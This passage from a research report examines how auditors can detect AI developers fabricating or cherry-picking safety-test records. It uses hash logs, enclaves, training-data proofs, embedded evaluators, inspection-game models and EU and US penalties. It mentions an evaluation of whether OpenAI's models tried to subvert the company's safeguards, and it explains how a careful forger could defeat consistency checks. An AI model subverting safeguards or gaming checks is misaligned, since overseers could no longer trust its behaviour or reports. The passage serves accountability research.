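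A zero-knowledge proof can show this, because it proves mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data. The developer in the four-record example could prove that the records under root 805 add up to 185 refusals without disclosing any of them. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the four numbers were true when they were logged. OpenMined similarly says that its own methods can extend trust from a few known sources but can't create it from nothing.

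An auditor who sees less of the data is less likely to notice anything strange in it. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* proposes that an auditor write an analysis program using mock data. If the developer approves the program, it runs on the real data and the auditor receives only the answer. This protects secrets well, but the auditor wouldn't notice if 300 transcripts contained the same typing error. The developer should at least commit to the data, by giving the auditor its Merkle root, before seeing the auditor's program.

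### Running a test inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory, so even the computer's administrator shouldn't be able to see or change what happens inside. The chip also has a private key that nobody is supposed to know.

Remote attestation lets an outside auditor check what software is running in the enclave. The auditor sends the chip a random number, which prevents the developer from reusing an old reply. The chip hashes the software in the enclave and signs the hash together with the random number. The auditor then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

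*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to AI safety tests. The developer and the auditor first check the enclave's attestation. The developer then encrypts its model so that only the enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with the test. Neither side sees the other's material, so the developer can't train the model on the questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score, with a signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Each enclave creates a new encryption key, so the auditor has to encrypt the test again for each new enclave. This prevents the developer from secretly repeating the test and publishing the best result.

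Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave but ran it uncompressed on the graphics chip (GPU).

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
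| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Same hourly price, no enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure appears to be for an ordinary processor without the enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At these rates, a refusal test with 2,000 answers of 60 tokens each would take about 18 hours and cost $7, compared with ten minutes and 14 cents on the GPU. That is affordable, but the largest models need many GPUs working together. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses GPUs with built-in enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal, but they noted in 2025 that such enclaves couldn't yet span several GPUs.

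The auditor also has to trust the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon's cloud business in this experiment. If a developer used chips it had designed itself, the auditor would have to trust the company being audited. Researchers have also found several ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on hardware from different makers would make the result harder to falsify, but the model or the questions could then leak from more places.

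Bicakci applies the same idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. For each application, the enclave signs a bundle containing the score, a timestamp, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input to the model, and the approved model and scoring rules. If an official later raises the score, it no longer matches its hash. If someone swaps the model, the enclave's hash differs from the one on the approved list. Bicakci gives no measurements of overhead, because this is a design, not a working system.

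Two weaknesses in the design would also matter in an AI audit. First, the computer that initially receives and hashes the application is outside the enclave, so someone who controls it could remove a page before anything is sealed. Second, someone has to maintain the list of approved hashes. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency does this itself and would prefer an independent body. An AI developer would have the same conflict if it decided which version of its own test program was approved.

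### Proving what a model learned from

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed tests, called "proof-of-training-data", for checking a developer's claim that it trained a model on a certain dataset. The tests are cheaper than training the model again, which would be very expensive and wouldn't show whether the claim is true, because two runs rarely produce identical weights even when the developer is honest. For the tests, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

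The most original test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers recent training data better than other text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a training text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unused texts − loss on *d*

Suppose the average loss on unused texts is 3.20. If the loss on *d* is 3.18 just before the model supposedly trained on it and 3.05 just after, memorization rises from 0.02 to 0.15. If a sample of texts shows no such jump, the model probably didn't train on them at the stated time.

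The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document would change the entire order, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of cheating on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They detected checkpoints made by averaging two others, because the model showed no sign of having memorized the data it had supposedly just been trained on. They also detected when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment. Testing 1% of the data added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any segments the auditor chose to retrain.

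Additional data was harder to find, because an auditor can't test for memory of a text they don't know about. Retraining a suspicious segment did reveal additions, and large additions also moved the weights unusually far. But a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would probably go undetected. The method can show that a model learned from the declared data, but it is much weaker evidence that the model learned from nothing else. That is a serious limitation for an auditor checking whether the test questions were in the training data. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its training data as it learns.

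*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that detects hidden additions to the training data by keeping a signed hash chain during training. For every update to the model, the log records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, along with hashes of the data. The system repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check whether the declared data produces the recorded change. If a developer slipped extra data into 300 updates, the chance of repeating at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer. In the paper's comparison, the system detected nearly all additions large enough to affect the model meaningfully, while the memorization method of Choi and colleagues couldn't reliably detect added data.

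However, the program that signs this log runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't copy or forge it. This assumption is weak for a large AI company, which has skilled engineers and full control of the machine. An auditor can search the log for a particular test question, but would presumably miss a reworded version because its hash would differ.

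Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, send out a Merkle root after each pass through the data and only then choose which segments to repeat. The chance of catching a fabricated segment follows the sampling formula for traced records, so if 10% are fabricated, repeating 29 segments gives at least a 95% chance of catching one. They also tested whether statistics alone could expose invented training runs. None of their statistical detectors could distinguish an honest run from a fake that replayed a genuine run's statistics, but repeating the calculations could. This is some of the most direct evidence that consistency checks can fail against a careful forger, although the models had at most 500,000 parameters. The SciCheck method rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs.

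Security chips can also link a dataset to a model. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) demonstrated this for fine-tuning, the extra training of an existing model. The prototype had no outside audit and worked only with data that was publicly available online.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training would keep both the data and the model secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from that data. Auditors can later ask questions about both. But *ZKPROV* (2025) considers proofs of the whole training process generally impractical for large language models, and instead proves only that a model is tied to an authorised dataset. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), verifying the training is "hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

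### True inputs and missing runs

These methods can show that a record hasn't changed or that a stated program ran, but not that the information going in was true or that the developer logged every run. The table applies this to the five faults in the invented refusal test.

| Fault | Log with roots sent to an outsider | Test inside an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Invented transcripts | Not caught if the developer invents them before sealing the log | Caught |
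| Scores changed later | Caught | Caught |
| Only the best runs supplied | Caught if every run enters the log | Caught if the auditor supplies the test |
| A whole test left out | Caught if every run enters the log | Not caught |
| Test staged with a special filter | Not caught | Caught only if customers' requests also run in an enclave |

To find missing runs, the auditor needs a record that the developer can't easily avoid creating. For example, the job scheduler could number jobs in sequence and log each one before it starts, so that a missing transcript would leave a visible gap. The auditor would still need an outside figure, such as a cloud bill, to detect tests run on machines that don't use this scheduler.

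These methods don't help verify records made before the log began. A developer can seal last March's transcripts today, but it has had months to change them.

### Watching the test

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by running the test or sitting beside the person who does. If the auditor brings the prompts and leaves with a copy of the transcripts, nobody has a chance to invent or alter them afterwards.

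The auditor still needs evidence that the right model is answering, and can get it by replaying some of the output. The developer also knows when the test is happening and could tighten a filter for that day, so unannounced tests are better. Watching is also expensive.

An evaluator who works inside the company for months can watch much more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such "embedded evaluators", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first one. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

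The right to publish was harder to agree on. Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without such control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also reports a proposal to have company staff observe the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this account of its demands didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

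Anthropic gave METR more generous terms, under which it can publish without approval. Infobae reports that Anthropic can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden information. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Unlike bank examiners, who come from a regulator with legal powers, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

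Embedded evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about telling an evaluator that a record looks wrong.

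On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these evaluators can see saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right at least for Apollo Research, which gets "selected" models and data for the first stage of its work.

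Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One claim they will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use. Much of the evidence for this will be in logs recorded before the team arrived, so the team can't witness them being made.

Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so. If an employee said that someone had deleted part of a monitoring log, Apollo Research would need OpenAI to confirm this before publishing it, unless it had other evidence. If OpenAI had sent Apollo Research a root of that log every evening, Apollo Research could ask for the current log and show that it no longer matched the earlier roots.

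## What careful fabrication can defeat and how penalties change the odds

A forger who knows how the auditor tests records for authenticity can run the tests first and revise the false records until they pass. If the forger also controls every source the auditor might compare the records with, the forger can change those sources to match. Such a forger can pass every test, as long as some false set of records would satisfy them all.

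Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved a version of this for fairness audits, showing that a company that knows the auditor's reference can always look both fair and honest. Detectors of machine-written text are limited for a similar reason, since no test can distinguish two things that match on everything it measures. The argument appears valid, but it applies to a real company only if both premises hold for that company.

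### What the forger knows and controls

Most of the tests are public, so anyone can read how the GRIM test works or how Token-DiFR scores an answer. An auditor can keep the reference data and the choice of records secret, but this secrecy weakens with repeated audits, because each one shows the company another sample of what the auditor asks for.

A developer that knows how an auditor checks for fabrication may still be unable to defeat the check. However well it understands hash functions, it can't alter a transcript undetected if the auditor already holds the transcript's hash. Controlling the sources of evidence therefore matters more than knowing the tests. Parmalat's managers could forge a letter from a bank but not the bank's own ledger. When a developer runs a refusal test on its own machines, though, outsiders may have no record of it, in which case the developer controls every source.

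Small falsifications are also much easier to hide than large ones. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in a fairness audit of two groups of 200 people, a company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two of the 400 answers. If the auditor already knows 50 of the answers, and each has an 80% chance of going unrecognised by the company, the sampling formula for traced records gives only about an 18% chance of catching the two changes.

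### What it costs to keep a false story consistent

One transcript and the five sources it points to form 15 pairs of records that must agree. A program can easily make them agree if it invents all six records together. It is harder to make false records fit genuine ones that the forger can't change or has forgotten about, such as an engineer's message complaining that the test machines were down that afternoon.

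Fabrication also gets harder with each question, because a dishonest company has to invent an answer that fits everything it has already said and then stick to it, while an honest one can look the answer up. An auditor can exploit this by asking unplanned questions several weeks apart. Language models probably make a false story easier to maintain, but nobody appears to have measured how much effort this takes for AI developers' records.

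Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite a data-sharing programme at Meta that suffered a major setback when outsiders found inconsistencies in the data it had given to scientists. This is evidence that outsiders can receive bad data and notice the problem, but not that anyone at Meta falsified the data.

People who know about a fabrication may also talk. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance per year of telling an outsider, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance that at least one talks within three years is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If three people know, it is about 17%. The 2% is invented. The true chances could be lower, because people who share a secret may well pressure one another to keep it. AI agents could lower them further, because a manager who has an agent write the false transcripts needs fewer accomplices.

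### Genuine records, chosen selectively

A developer that supplies only its favourable records doesn't need to forge anything. The records are real and unaltered, so they pass tests of authenticity and integrity. Only the claim that they are complete or a fair sample is false.

A large test limits how much a developer can gain by repeating the whole test and reporting the best result, but it gives no protection if the developer can choose which individual runs to report. Suppose a model complies with 6% of dangerous requests, and the developer repeats a 2,000-run test ten times. The best of the ten results would typically show a compliance rate of about 5.2%, because results of tests this large vary little by chance. If the test had only 50 runs, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of the ten repetitions showed no compliance at all.

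Statistical comparisons can also miss selectively supplied data. Fukuchi and colleagues consider a detector that knows the true distribution of the data and must decide whether a sample is honest or deliberately chosen, when each is equally likely. The detector's advantage is the difference between its chance of being right and the 50% it would get by guessing. They proved an upper limit on this advantage for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test that measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The closer the chosen sample is to the full data, the lower the limit.

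They argue that any real detector would do worse, because it would have less information. The argument is convincing for the test they analysed, but the proof doesn't cover every other test an auditor might use.

The best defence is to get a count of the runs from a source the developer doesn't control. Without that count, the developer could at least register the prompts and the number of runs with the auditor before starting. It could still try tests privately first and register only one it expected to pass, so the auditor should choose some of the prompts.

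### What a flagged dataset shows

Suppose a test catches 80% of fabricated datasets and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 2% of all datasets are fabricated, then out of 1,000 datasets, 20 are fabricated and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 genuine ones. Only 16 of the 65 flagged datasets are fabricated, or about 25%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

P(fabricated | flagged) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

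The answer depends heavily on how common fabrication was to begin with, which is called the base rate.

| Base rate | Share of flagged datasets that are fabricated | Share of unflagged datasets that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |

Nobody knows how often AI developers' records are false. An auditor who tests a dataset because an employee said it was false should start with a much higher estimate of that probability than one who picked it at random. Two auditors could therefore run the same test, get the same result and reasonably draw different conclusions.

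The 80% detection rate is also uncertain. A test may catch 80% of the fabrications in an experiment but almost none of those made by a forger who has read about the experiment. A clean result would then be very weak evidence that the data is authentic, even though a calculation using the 80% rate makes it look reassuring.

### Tests that share a cause

A second test can make a flag much more convincing. At a base rate of 2%, there are 2 fabricated datasets for every 98 genuine ones, so the odds of fabrication are 2 to 98. The first test flags fabricated datasets 16 times as often as genuine ones (0.80/0.05), so after a flag the odds are 32 to 98. If a second test is equally good and fully independent, a flag from it multiplies the odds by 16 again, making them 512 to 98, or a probability of about 84%.

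But suppose the first test looks for repeated rows and the second for matching run times. A fault that records some runs twice after a restart would trigger both, so the auditor needs to know how often the second test flags genuine datasets that the first has already flagged. If this is 60% instead of 5%, and the second test still flags 80% of the fabricated ones, the second flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by only 0.80/0.60, or about 1.3. The probability of fabrication rises from 25% to about 30%, instead of to 84%.

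Passing several tests can mislead an auditor, because a forger who uses one program to make the run numbers, times and token counts agree may pass three consistency checks for that one reason. An auditor learns more from a second test if failing it would have different innocent explanations and passing it would require a different kind of forgery. After finding repeated rows, for example, asking the cloud provider for a bill would be better than testing the last digits.

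### Following up a flag fairly

A 25% chance of fabrication is a good reason to stop relying on a dataset until someone explains the result, but it is far too low to justify an accusation. The auditor should first make a secure copy of the records, so that nobody can quietly correct them, and run the same test on logs that are known to be genuine.

The auditor then has to tell the company what is wrong without helping it construct an explanation. It could say that the times of 300 runs seem impossible without saying which other records it plans to compare them with. If the company blames a restart, the auditor can look for the restart in a log kept by another team or an outside provider. The auditor should also disclose how many tests it ran, because one flag from 40 tests is much less surprising than one flag from a single test.

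Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without letting the companies unduly influence the conclusions. If doubts remain, the auditor can decline to rely on the transcripts, as medical reviewers do with doubtful trials. The auditor would need evidence about what someone did and knew to say that the developer invented them.

### When fabrication pays

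Game theorists began studying inspections in the 1960s while working on arms control, and later applied the same ideas to auditing. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes a contest between an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party that may manipulate data to hide a violation.

In the simplest version, a company gains *G* from fabricating records and pays a penalty *P* with probability *p*. Ignoring any other losses, fabrication pays on average when

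*G* > *p* × *P*

If the gain is €50 million and the fine €300 million, *p* must exceed 50/300, or about 17%, before honesty pays better.

This assumes that a company keeps the gain after it is caught. If it also loses the gain, the threshold falls to *G*/(*G* + *P*), or about 14%. Other losses lower the threshold too. If the company keeps its gain but would lose another €200 million in business, the threshold is 50/500, or 10%.

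But *p* is the chance of paying the penalty, which may be much lower than the chance that a test flags the records. Suppose the auditor flags 80% of fabrications, investigators can prove half of those, and the regulator imposes the full fine in 40% of the proven cases and none in the rest. Then *p* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%, and fabrication is still slightly profitable.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from data protection. An auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of detecting a fault in a control they inspect. The chance of finding any particular fault is therefore 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. Over three yearly audits, it rises to 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%.

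The three-year figure holds only if each audit is independent. If the auditor inspects the same 8 controls every year, a fault in one of the other 12 will never be found, and the chance of finding a fault over three years is only about 40%. Similarly, false records that passed the auditor's tests in the first year may well pass the same tests in the second.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that raising the chance of detection encourages compliance more than raising the fine does. In its model, a company complies if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the sum of the fine and other losses. Doubling the chance of detection doubles the expected loss, but doubling the fine raises it by less because the other losses stay the same.

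### How both sides adapt

So far we have assumed that the auditor's effort is fixed. In practice, an auditor who rarely finds anything may search less thoroughly, and a company may notice.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game of this kind. They designed it for training AI models, with one model checking another, but the same algebra can describe a company and its auditor. Neither side has a fixed best choice. If the auditor always checks, the company is honest and the checks are a waste of money. If the auditor never checks, the company cheats. The only equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, is a mixture:

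share of honest behaviour = (*v* − *a*) / (*v* + *f*)

chance of a check = *G* / *P*

Here *v* is what the auditor gains from catching a cheat, *a* is the cost of a check, and *f* is the extra cost of checking an honest company. If these are 10, 1 and 2, companies are honest 9/12, or 75%, of the time. If a company gains €50 million by cheating and the fine is €300 million, the auditor checks about 17% of the time.

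Doubling the fine to €600 million would halve the rate of checks to about 8%, but companies would still cheat 25% of the time. The larger fine deters cheating at first, but the auditor responds by checking less, until cheating is worth the risk again. Agarwal and colleagues note that behaviour doesn't necessarily settle at this equilibrium, so the exact rates shouldn't be taken as predictions.

One solution is for the auditor to commit in advance to how often it will check, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If a contract or law requires the auditor to check 20% of the time, the audited company in this example does better by being honest, no matter how rarely the auditor finds anything. The auditor can announce the rate but should keep secret which records it will check.

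Better tools can have a similar effect to larger fines. *Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process* (Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger, 2025), a preliminary working paper, models a financial auditor who uses an AI tool to judge whether a client's internal controls are weak, and then decides how hard to look for fraud. In the model, managers commit less fraud when the auditor has the tool, but the auditor also works less, so any fraud is more likely to go undetected. These two effects cancel out, so the overall probability of undetected fraud stays the same.

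In this model, the probability of undetected fraud is *c*/(*bD*), where *c* is the cost of the auditor's effort, *b* is how effective that effort is, and *D* is what the auditor loses by missing a fraud. The fine doesn't appear in the formula. The table uses the version of the model without the AI tool and assumes a gain of €50 million and a *c*/(*bD*) of 3%.

| Fine | Probability of fraud | Chance of detecting it | Probability of undetected fraud |
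|---|---|---|---|
| €300 million | 3.5% | 14.3% | 3% |
| €600 million | 3.25% | 7.7% | 3% |

Doubling *D*, the auditor's own loss, would halve undetected fraud. The auditor's interests may also differ from the public's because the AI tool setting that saves the auditor the most work isn't always the one that deters the most fraud. In the paper's numerical example, however, fraud differed between the two settings by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

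Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger acknowledge that their model doesn't let the client tailor its data to mislead the tool. This is a serious gap here, because a well-informed forger would do exactly that. If the auditor works less because of a new tool and forgers can defeat that tool, undetected fraud could increase.

Payment rules could make an auditor keep looking. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, simulate a market in which governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. Companies can see how much a regulator has invested in detection before deciding whether to be safe. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, good regulators lose money because they deter unsafe behaviour. They then stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should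 have caught.

Such a rule works only if someone else can find out what the regulator missed. It may also encourage auditors to accuse honest companies, since they would face no penalty for a false accusation unless the rules included one. None of these models has been tested on the behaviour of real AI companies, but in all three the auditor's incentives matter at least as much as the size of the fine.

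### The duty to tell the truth in EU law

The European Union's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. Each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer may answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what the lawyers send.

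The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for negligent as well as intentional breaches. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, the figure used in the inspection game. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

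Because the law covers incomplete information, it applies when a developer supplies only selected data, which most authenticity tests miss. A developer that was asked for all its refusal tests but supplied only those with good results would risk a fine even if every transcript was genuine, although someone would still have to discover that the other tests existed.

As worded, this part of Article 101 applies only if the developer sends false information to the Commission, perhaps by including an auditor's mistaken report in its reply. Giving false transcripts to a private auditor such as METR or Apollo Research would not be enough. Another part of the Act sets a smaller penalty for misleading national authorities or notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some high-risk AI systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) gives the maximum as €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever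 is higher.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered safety, security and independent outside evaluations. Another set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of their training data.

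The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, and a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced any fine for a false answer. If a reply is inadequate, the Commission can then evaluate the model itself, and it can also fine a company that refuses access under Article 101.

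### American fines and protection for staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The largest developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A false statement to an auditor could presumably violate SB 53 because, unlike the EU's rule on requests for information, it isn't limited to what a developer tells the authorities.

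But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. A company that stood to gain $50 million would still profit even if it was certain to pay one fine. The law could still deter it if the state counted many separate violations or if the publicity drove customers away. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a large enough gain would exceed the fine there too.

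SB 53 may do more by protecting whistleblowers, because an employee can reveal a fabrication that no test would catch. Developers must not punish covered employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude the engineer who maintains the job scheduler. It applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and the list doesn't include outside auditors. A safety researcher who knew that 1,600 transcripts were invented would therefore have clearer protection for telling the state than for telling the auditor.
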